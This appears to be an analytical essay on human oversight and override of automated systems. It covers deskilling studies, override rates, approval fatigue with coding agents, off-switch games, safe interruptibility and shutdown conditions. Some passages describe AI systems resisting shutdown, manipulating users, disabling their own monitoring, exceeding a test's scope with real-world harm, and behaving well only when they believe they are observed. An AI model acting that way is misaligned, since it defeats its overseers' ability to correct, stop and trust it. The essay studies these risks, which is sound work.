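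A person who stops fewer bad actions isn't always paying less attention, though. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which an overseer gathers evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. How much is enough depends partly on how common faults are. Let *p* be the share of actions that are bad, *F* the cost of stopping a good action and *M* the cost of letting a bad one through. To keep total costs as low as possible, she should stop an action only if what she sees is more likely to come from a bad action than from a good one by a factor of at least

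(1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

Suppose a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, and that how suspicious actions look follows a bell curve for both good and bad actions, with the average bad action two standard deviations more suspicious than the average good one. An ideal overseer would then act as follows.

| Share of actions that are bad | Factor she requires | Bad actions she stops | Good actions she stops |
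|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.45 | 92% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.95 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95 | 17% | 0.16% |

The overseer is equally alert in every row, but she needs better evidence to conclude that a very reliable system has gone wrong. Out of 10,000 actions, she misses about 81 bad ones in the first row and about 8 in the last. Everyone is safer with the better system, even though she has much less control over its faults. An overseer who also gets bored will do worse than these figures.

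### Did Polish doctors get worse at finding polyps?

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The software was on for some dates and off for others, so the doctors still examined some patients without it.

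*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study didn't test how well doctors supervise the software, but a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone is presumably also less likely to notice when the software misses one.

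The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else may have changed that winter. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this heavier workload could explain the result (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

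Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any help. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become worse and the software only partly made up for it. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but an adjustment can't cover every difference between patients from a waiting list and those seen in an ordinary month.

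If the software was responsible, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and they still did almost half their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected the computer to help. If so, the problem was attention, which might return sooner than a lost skill.

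A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

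| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because some of those with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. So there is no clear sign that they learned anything from the software.

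Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect wears off when people stop using it. The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Their detection rate had been 28.3%, so the result is compatible with a later rate of anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and the trial can't rule out a fall of five percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Doctors have good reason to take the risk seriously, but nobody has yet shown that the loss of skill is large or lasting.

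Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who start their careers with the software may never develop the skills they would need to intervene. A study of doctors with decades of experience can't show whether that happens.

### What it costs to disagree

Some overseers notice a mistake and let it stand. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and roughly one in three people were put in the third group, which could expect very little. Clerks could override the computer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they let its decision stand in just over 99 in 100 cases, mostly because they had no time to consider the decisions in detail, but also because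 they feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override.

HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from a German research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group. Many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker. Others adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person's expectations, so not all of the few overrides corrected errors. Although clerks usually accepted the system's results, 80% of job centres said in a government evaluation that it should be changed. After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, the government decided to scrap it by the end of 2019.

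A clerk who can override a computer may agree with it even when she thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose her supervisor would blame her ten times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken agreement. If *q* is the chance that the computer is wrong, her expected blame is *q* units if she agrees and 10 × (1 − *q*) if she overrides. She will override only if *q* is more than 10/11, or about 91%. Better training wouldn't change that threshold, though it might help her become that certain more often.

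An override rate of 1% could be too low, too high or about right, depending on how often the computer was wrong. A better measure is whether people override mistakes more often than sound results. Researchers can rarely make this comparison outside a laboratory, but a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed them to.

Staff there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. The fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

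Staff overrode 34% of all flags, and 43% of the mistaken ones, by not investigating the case. The gap is modest, and investigating the other 57% of mistakenly flagged cases was not necessarily an error, because staff also investigated many cases without flags. There is clearer evidence that staff noticed something the tool had missed when its scores were too low. Among cases that the tool scored between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the others.

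De-Arteaga and colleagues say this was partly because staff still heard the calls and could look up the families' records themselves. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't show whether people hired after the tool was introduced would have done as well, or how staff would do if a hotline stopped training them to work without the score.

Frequent overrides can also make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges have often rejected a computer's recommendation to release a defendant, which has inflated detention rates. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites these judges, along with experiments in which people typically misjudged when to depart from a computer's advice. The judges were willing to intervene, but whether they had control in Pettit's sense depends on what they wanted.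 A judge who wanted to detain more people than the computer recommended was getting what she wanted, but one who wanted to detain only dangerous people may have ended up further from her aim than if she had accepted the computer's recommendations.

### Programmers who stop approving every step

Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, make far more decisions than a job centre does. Many ask for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, says users approve 93% of such requests. That could reflect fatigue, but careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that many were fine.

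Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

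Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from gates to switches. This isn't quite a move from active to virtual control. A user who tells the agent what to build has active control of the goal throughout. Approving individual steps that the agent proposed was already virtual control, provided she read them.

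The rise in interruptions is evidence that people keep watching the agent once they trust it, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input. New users have less need to interrupt the agent because they can turn down an action when it asks for permission.

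Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the averages would look the same if some experienced users watched closely and interrupted often while others turned on automatic approval and stopped watching. Telling these groups apart would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each one let through.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The obvious explanation is that the agent had less to correct. Programmers can also test an agent's code before they release it and may find mistakes they missed while the agent was working, but a lawyer has no such chance once an agent has sent a letter.

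Experienced programmers don't always use that advantage well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would follow its plan. Someone who approves a plan but never looks at the actions controls what the agent proposes, which may differ from what it does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of how people supervise agentic systems in real settings are only beginning.

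Careless approval may also affect how the system later behaves. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. If a company trains its agents on what users accepted, an action that a tired programmer approved without checking could be treated as an example of good work.

### What might keep an override usable

One remedy with some experimental support is to make people answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But the Polish clerks were accountable too, and it made them more obedient to the computer because they feared having to defend an override. Requiring people to explain every decision, including those that agree with the computer, gives them a reason to look at the evidence, while requiring explanations only for overrides gives them a reason to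 avoid overriding.

Allegheny County's rule was of the second kind, since only a decision *not* to investigate a flagged case needed approval. Among cases that met the criterion for a flag, staff investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. The score must account for some of the increase, so the effect of the approval rule alone is unclear. An employer could instead require a short reason for every decision. At three minutes each, that would take 50 hours for every 1,000 decisions, and reviewers might soon paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, without notice, would take five hours and be harder to prepare for.

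Planted faults help measure how many errors a reviewer catches and might keep her alert, but they also lead her to expect more faults than really occur. The system in the table goes wrong once in 1,000 actions. Suppose planted faults make its overseer behave as though it went wrong once in 100. In 10,000 real actions, she will now stop about six of the ten bad ones instead of two, but also about 360 good ones instead of 16. This does more harm than good unless a missed fault is more than 80 times as harmful as a needless stop, and the example assumed 20 times. Planted faults can therefore make matters worse if the overseer was already doing her job well. They make more sense when reviewers have stopped looking or care too little about missed faults. Someone also has to make sure that the planted faults never take effect.

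The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, like the practice pilots get by flying without the autopilot. The colonoscopy studies are only indirect evidence about this. The Polish doctors had plenty of unaided practice and their detection rate still fell, so practice may not help if the problem is that people relax when they know the software will be back. Practice can also put patients at risk. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with the software and 31.9% before they had it, so making them work without it might mean missing a polyp in seven or eight more of every 100 patients. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so practising without it would have made little difference to their detection rate.

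Asking people to check everything is probably one of the worst remedies, though it is the most obvious. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every one in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases.

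How much people need to check also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The second system's errors were presumably easier to single out.

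Sending reviewers only the riskier cases also makes faults more common among the cases they see. In the earlier example, the fifth of actions that the software picked out contained 70% of the bad ones, so if one action in 100 is bad overall, 3.5 in 100 of those the reviewer sees are bad. She has less to read and more reason to expect a fault, without anyone planting faults. But she gets no practice at recognising the kinds of fault the software misses, which are the ones people would most need her to catch.

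## Does an automated system act differently because people can switch it off?

Some automated systems can't act differently because people can switch them off. A machine that sorts parcels by fixed rules sends a given parcel down the same chute whether or not its stop button is connected. The person watching can correct what the machine does, as Black could correct Jones's vote, but she can't deter it, because nothing in its program depends on her. The button may still influence the manufacturer, because customers who keep switching off sorters that jam give the company a reason to build one that doesn't jam.

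A system that learns from results can adjust to an override without any model of the person who uses it. If it earns less reward whenever someone stops it, it may gradually come to act in ways that get it stopped less often. A system that predicts how people will react can adjust before anyone has stopped it. Language models learn from text that describes people switching machines off, so an agent built on one may be able to do this without ever having been stopped itself. Such a system "expects" an override in the sense that its choices depend on an estimate of how likely one is.

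Officials who anticipate an overseer's response usually want to avoid a reversal they would dislike. A machine can have a similar reason without disliking anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design that would remove this reason. In their game, a robot has three options. It can carry out an act without consulting a person, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to allow the act or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to achieve as much as possible of what she values, but it isn't sure how much she values this act. It therefore has no aim that conflicts with hers,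 unlike the agent in the line game, who wanted 10 when his overseer wanted 4.

Suppose the person who can switch off a robot always allows acts she considers good and stops the others. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets the value of the act when the act is good and zero when it is bad. Waiting is never worse than going ahead or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be either good or bad, because her decision depends on which it is. A switch that lightning might trip would give the robot no such reason to wait, because lightning is as likely to stop a good act as a bad one.

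People make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly work out what was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly.

A simple version of the game shows how good the person has to be. Suppose a good act is worth 10 points and a harmful one costs 10. The robot thinks a share *p* of the acts it would propose are harmful, and the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the act is good or harmful. Going ahead is worth

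10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10(1 − 2*p*)

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the act is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the act is harmful and she allows it by mistake:

10(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) − 10*pe* = 10(1 − *p* − *e*)

Waiting is therefore better than going ahead only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be without her (*e* is less than *p*).

| Acts the robot thinks are harmful | Go ahead | Wait for a person who errs 1% of the time | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
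|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.00 | 3.90 | 3.50 |
| 20% | 6.00 | 7.90 | 7.50 |
| 2% | 9.60 | 9.70 | 9.30 |
| 0.1% | 9.98 | 9.89 | 9.49 |

The first row shows that an off switch can make a robot bolder. A robot that thought 60% of its ideas were harmful would switch itself off if it had no one to ask, because acting is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth zero, but it should propose every idea if a competent person controls the switch. A reporter who stops checking his spelling because his editor will fix it relies on oversight in much the same way, but in the robot's case the result is better than it would have been without the overseer.

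### When the switch is hardly ever needed

The gain from waiting is 10(*p* − *e*), so as the robot improves and needs overriding less often, it has less reason to preserve the override. If 2% of its acts are harmful, the person must err less than 2% of the time for waiting to help. If 0.1% are harmful, she must err less than once in 1,000 decisions. People who watch for rare faults tend to miss more of them, so *e* may rise as *p* falls.

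A person who approves everything gives the robot no reason to wait. She stops neither good acts nor harmful ones, so waiting and going ahead are both worth 10(1 − 2*p*), and any delay in getting her approval would make going ahead the better choice.

Her approvals may also lead the robot to stop waiting for her. Suppose it starts with no idea how often its acts are harmful and treats each approval as proof that an act was good. Under a standard formula, the rule of succession, the chance that its next act is harmful is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* approvals in a row. That is 2% after 48 approvals and 0.1% after 998. If she errs 1% of the time, the robot should still wait for her after 48 approvals but not after 998.

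These figures allow the overseer few errors because they assume that a harmful act is only as bad as a good act is good. If a harmful act loses 100 points instead of 10, she can err up to about 17% of the time when *p* is 2%, and about 1% when *p* is 0.1%. In this game, a robot therefore has much more reason to keep a switch that guards against disasters than one that guards against nuisances.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume, more generously, that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision. In their model, a person who errs 2% of the time with 10 points at stake would err about 40% of the time with 1 point at stake and 0.04% with 20. This seems right for a person choosing between two routes home, but less so for a reviewer who has 72 seconds per file and may not find out until later which files mattered.

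For this kind of person, and a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they prove that the gain from waiting is

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how much her chance of allowing an act rises with its value. The robot's uncertainty increases the gain if her decisions follow the value of the act. Its confidence reduces the gain because a confident robot expects to lose more each time she overrules it.

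### Is the robot right to stop waiting?

If the robot's estimates are correct, it bypasses the person only when she would be worse off if it waited, though she might still object that it didn't ask her. But people want an override mainly for cases in which the system's estimates are wrong. Suppose 20% of a robot's acts are harmful but it puts the figure at 0.1%. It will bypass a person who errs 1% of the time and average 6.0 points per act, when waiting for her decision would have averaged 7.9. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this objection to the general approach behind the game. A system that starts with inaccurate beliefs about people's values may ignore the instructions that would have corrected it.

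Designers might respond by making the robot more uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when a person who isn't fully rational sends the robot signals about her preferences, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since *e* still has to be below *p*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for its customers, and that the loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from. A company selling such robots would be under pressure to make them more confident.

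They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the person's values only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The game also lasts only one round. The 998 approvals suggest why more rounds could matter, but both papers leave repeated play to later work.

The most serious objection is that the game assumes the robot has the same aim as the person from the start. If training gives a system some other aim, it has no reason to value her opinion, and it is back in the line game, except that it can also disable the overseer. The game was meant to show what designers should aim for, so this objection doesn't refute it, but it does limit what we can learn from it about systems already built by other means.

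Even the robot in the game gives people less control than Pettit would require, because it accepts oversight only while it calculates that its overseer is useful.

### Learning as if nobody had interfered

Another approach is to keep the override from affecting what a system learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a system might earn more reward when nobody interrupts it, and so learn to disable the button used to interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the system to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

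A delivery robot might earn 10 points for taking a path by the river and 8 for going by the street. A person stops it on half of its river trips and sends it home with no points. If it learns from the points it receives, it will value the river path at 5 and switch to the street. A safely interruptible robot will keep valuing the river path at 10. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once and summarises the aim as learning how the environment works "without learning the interruption pattern".

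Some ordinary learning methods already do this. Q-learning estimates the reward the robot would get if it made the best choice at every later step, even when someone forced it to do something else, so the trips home don't lower its estimate for the river path. Sarsa learns from the steps that actually followed, including forced ones, so the trips home would lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so.

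A safely interruptible agent is like a reporter who learns nothing from his editor's cuts. If she cuts a libel on Monday, he files another on Tuesday. Pettit allows that she could still have virtual control, since no libel gets into print. But editors normally hope that their presence will influence what reporters write, and a newspaper would not have enough editors if it didn't. Safe interruptibility deliberately gives up that influence to protect people's power to correct the agent.

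The sacrifice makes sense if the system would learn the wrong lesson. A reporter whose editor cuts a libel can usually tell that the editor objects to the libel. A robot that loses reward when someone stops it by the river could learn to avoid the river, to go there when that person is at lunch, or to block the signal from the stop button. People who want the robot to keep off the river path can change the reward for taking it and keep the button for emergencies. They have to remember to change the reward, though, or the robot will head for the river every day.

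A related method compensates a system for being switched off. If it would earn 10 points by carrying on and nothing by stopping, its designers give it 10 points for stopping, so it gains nothing by interfering with the button. But it also gains nothing by maintaining the button, since repairing a loose wire takes effort and earns no points. Carey and Everitt report that such a system needn't preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure that it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that resist shutdown. A refinement solves the last problem by making the system prepare for an instruction to stop without trying to influence whether one comes. The system still has no incentive to tell people what they need to know before they decide whether to stop it.

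### Conditions on the system and on the person

Carey and Everitt try to define exactly when a person controls whether a system shuts down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might manipulate a user into not asking it to stop or, if she does ask, open a new chat window. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

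*Obedience* means that the system is certain to shut down if the person asks it to:

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

*H* = 0 means that she makes the request, and *S* = 0 means that the system and any other agents it has created are shut down. The "do" means that we imagine her making the request regardless of what would have led up to it, so the condition covers requests she never makes.

*Vigilance* requires the person to request a shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it. She may also stop it when she doesn't need to. The system has to ensure that she is vigilant, so it fails if she lets it run because it hid something from her.

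*Caution* means that shutting the system down would be expected to leave people no worse off than some neutral level. Without this condition, a system could obey every request to shut down and still keep running by making itself indispensable. If it ran the electricity network and stopping it would black out a city, even a vigilant person might never ask it to stop. An editor can face the same difficulty if a bad story arrives at midnight and cutting it would leave the front page blank.

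Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions leaves people no worse off, on average, than the neutral level. The conditions don't require anyone to use the switch. If the system never does anything worth stopping, a vigilant person can leave it running permanently and be as much in control as someone who stops it every day.

They also define a weaker kind of obedience, which requires only that the person never makes a request that the system ignores. This condition doesn't test a system whose override is never used, because a system that nobody asks to stop meets it even if it would have resisted the first request. The compensated system described above is guaranteed to have only this weaker kind of obedience, and only under further assumptions.

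Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. They imagine a chatbot that tricks users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. Its users get the shutdowns they need, but they don't control it. If a user came to want simply to be obeyed, the chatbot would still disobey her, and she would have been better off with it switched off.

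Carey and Everitt base this judgment on a test from the AI researcher Alex Turner, which considers what would happen if the person changed her mind. They prove that a system passes the test, for every change of mind that leaves her as vigilant as before, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Pettit sets a similar requirement for an editor, who must be able to secure whatever standard she has rather than happen to get it. But he requires only general reliability, while Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance with probability 1. The overseers who stopped 8.6% of bad actions would fall far short of that standard, and even an editor who misses one libel in two hundred would fail it.

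Their conditions also allow some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the cure outweighs the rest. The conditions are also hard to apply in practice, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for people. If engineers could write that down accurately enough to check the conditions, they could build a system to pursue it directly and would need a switch much less. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the conditions as a target for imperfect methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or favouring actions that people can reverse.

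### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers now also try to train systems to accept correction, partly by describing the conduct they want. This training is control by set-up, like choosing a jury by lot, unless people can retrain the system later. The best-known description is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models and which Fortune (2026) covered in January. *Claude's Constitution*, whose main writers are Askell and Carlsmith, says that if an appropriate person tries to stop Claude from doing something or to pause it entirely, Claude shouldn't use illegitimate means to prevent this, including lying, sabotage and trying to escape to other computers. Claude may object openly, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to come much closer to obedience when people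 tell it to stop than when they tell it to act.

The argument for accepting correction is that people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgment are good enough to trust. A model with good values loses little by accepting correction, because the two will rarely conflict badly, and accepting it could prevent a disaster if the model's values are bad. In the off-switch game's terms, people don't know *p*, and the model's own estimate of it is part of what they need to check.

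A robot in that game stops waiting once it is sure enough of itself. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, and doesn't want this to be "contingent on Claude accepting" the argument for it. This only partly meets Pettit's demand that control not depend on the agent's goodwill, because the control still depends on a disposition in the system, though one that Anthropic has tried to make independent of the system's other opinions.

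Anthropic doesn't aim to make Claude indifferent to interruption either. It tells Claude about the override and the reasons for it, and asks Claude to anticipate the people responsible for it by avoiding actions they "would prohibit if asked". But Claude is also supposed to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing or testing it. Together, these instructions mean that Claude should consider what people would object to, but not how likely they are to catch it. A good reporter might treat his editor's standards the same way, keeping libel out of his copy even when she is ill and can't check it.

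Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the document. The document also doesn't fully apply to some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses. It is therefore good evidence of what the company wants, but much weaker evidence of what a given model would do if someone tried to switch it off.

### Unable or unwilling?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They based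 the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

The earlier formula for interference, *w* × *s*, helps explain why the reason matters. Let *w* now be the chance that a system would try to escape its overseers' control, and *s* the chance that it would succeed. If *w* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.01, the risk of escape is 0.5%. If a later system has the same *w* but an *s* of 0.5, the risk is 25%. A judgment that rests on limited capabilities is a judgment about *s*, so it has to be made again for each more capable model. In the meantime a low *s* is worth having, and republicans might even prefer it to a low *w*, since it doesn't depend on the system's good nature.

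Evidence about *w* is harder to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them while doing routine work. The company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Why good behaviour under observation proves so little

It can be hard to explain why a system's behaviour improves. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude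 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have been aware that they were being evaluated.

A model that shares its overseers' standards will behave well in a test, and so will one that doesn't share them but predicts that it would be caught. Suppose the second model would gain 1 point by breaking a rule unobserved and lose 9 if someone were watching. It will break the rule only if it estimates the chance of being watched at below 10%. If the test is recognizable as a test, its estimate will be far higher and it will do exactly what the first model does, so ten thousand such tests would be no better than one at telling the two models apart.

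Tests that the model mistakes for real use are much more useful. If one test in 20 brought its estimate below 10%, and the tests were independent, its chance of getting through 100 tests without breaking the rule would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But testers may not know which tests convinced the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

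People learn more from bad behaviour in an obvious test than from good behaviour. A model that breaks a rule when it expects to be caught evidently doesn't share the standard or doesn't understand it, and fear of the consequences isn't stopping it.

With people and institutions, one way to tell whether an agent agreed with its overseer or was only anticipating an override was to remove the overseer's power, tell the agent it was gone and see what changed. This should be easier with software, because engineers can run thousands of copies of the same model, telling half that people are monitoring them and half that nobody is, whereas nobody could rerun the Federal Trade Commission without its Senate subcommittee. If the two groups behave differently, monitoring affects the model's conduct. If they behave alike, monitoring may have no effect on the model, or the model may have treated the claim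 that nobody was watching as false, since testers might say this while watching.

Carey and Everitt define control by what a system does, partly because outsiders can test behaviour without seeing the system's internal workings. But their obedience condition covers requests that nobody has made, and a model's response to those may depend on whether it thinks anyone could enforce them. They suggest detecting lies with tools that examine a model's internal workings. Similar tools might show whether a model had recognised a test, so that people could at least ignore good results from the tests it had recognised.
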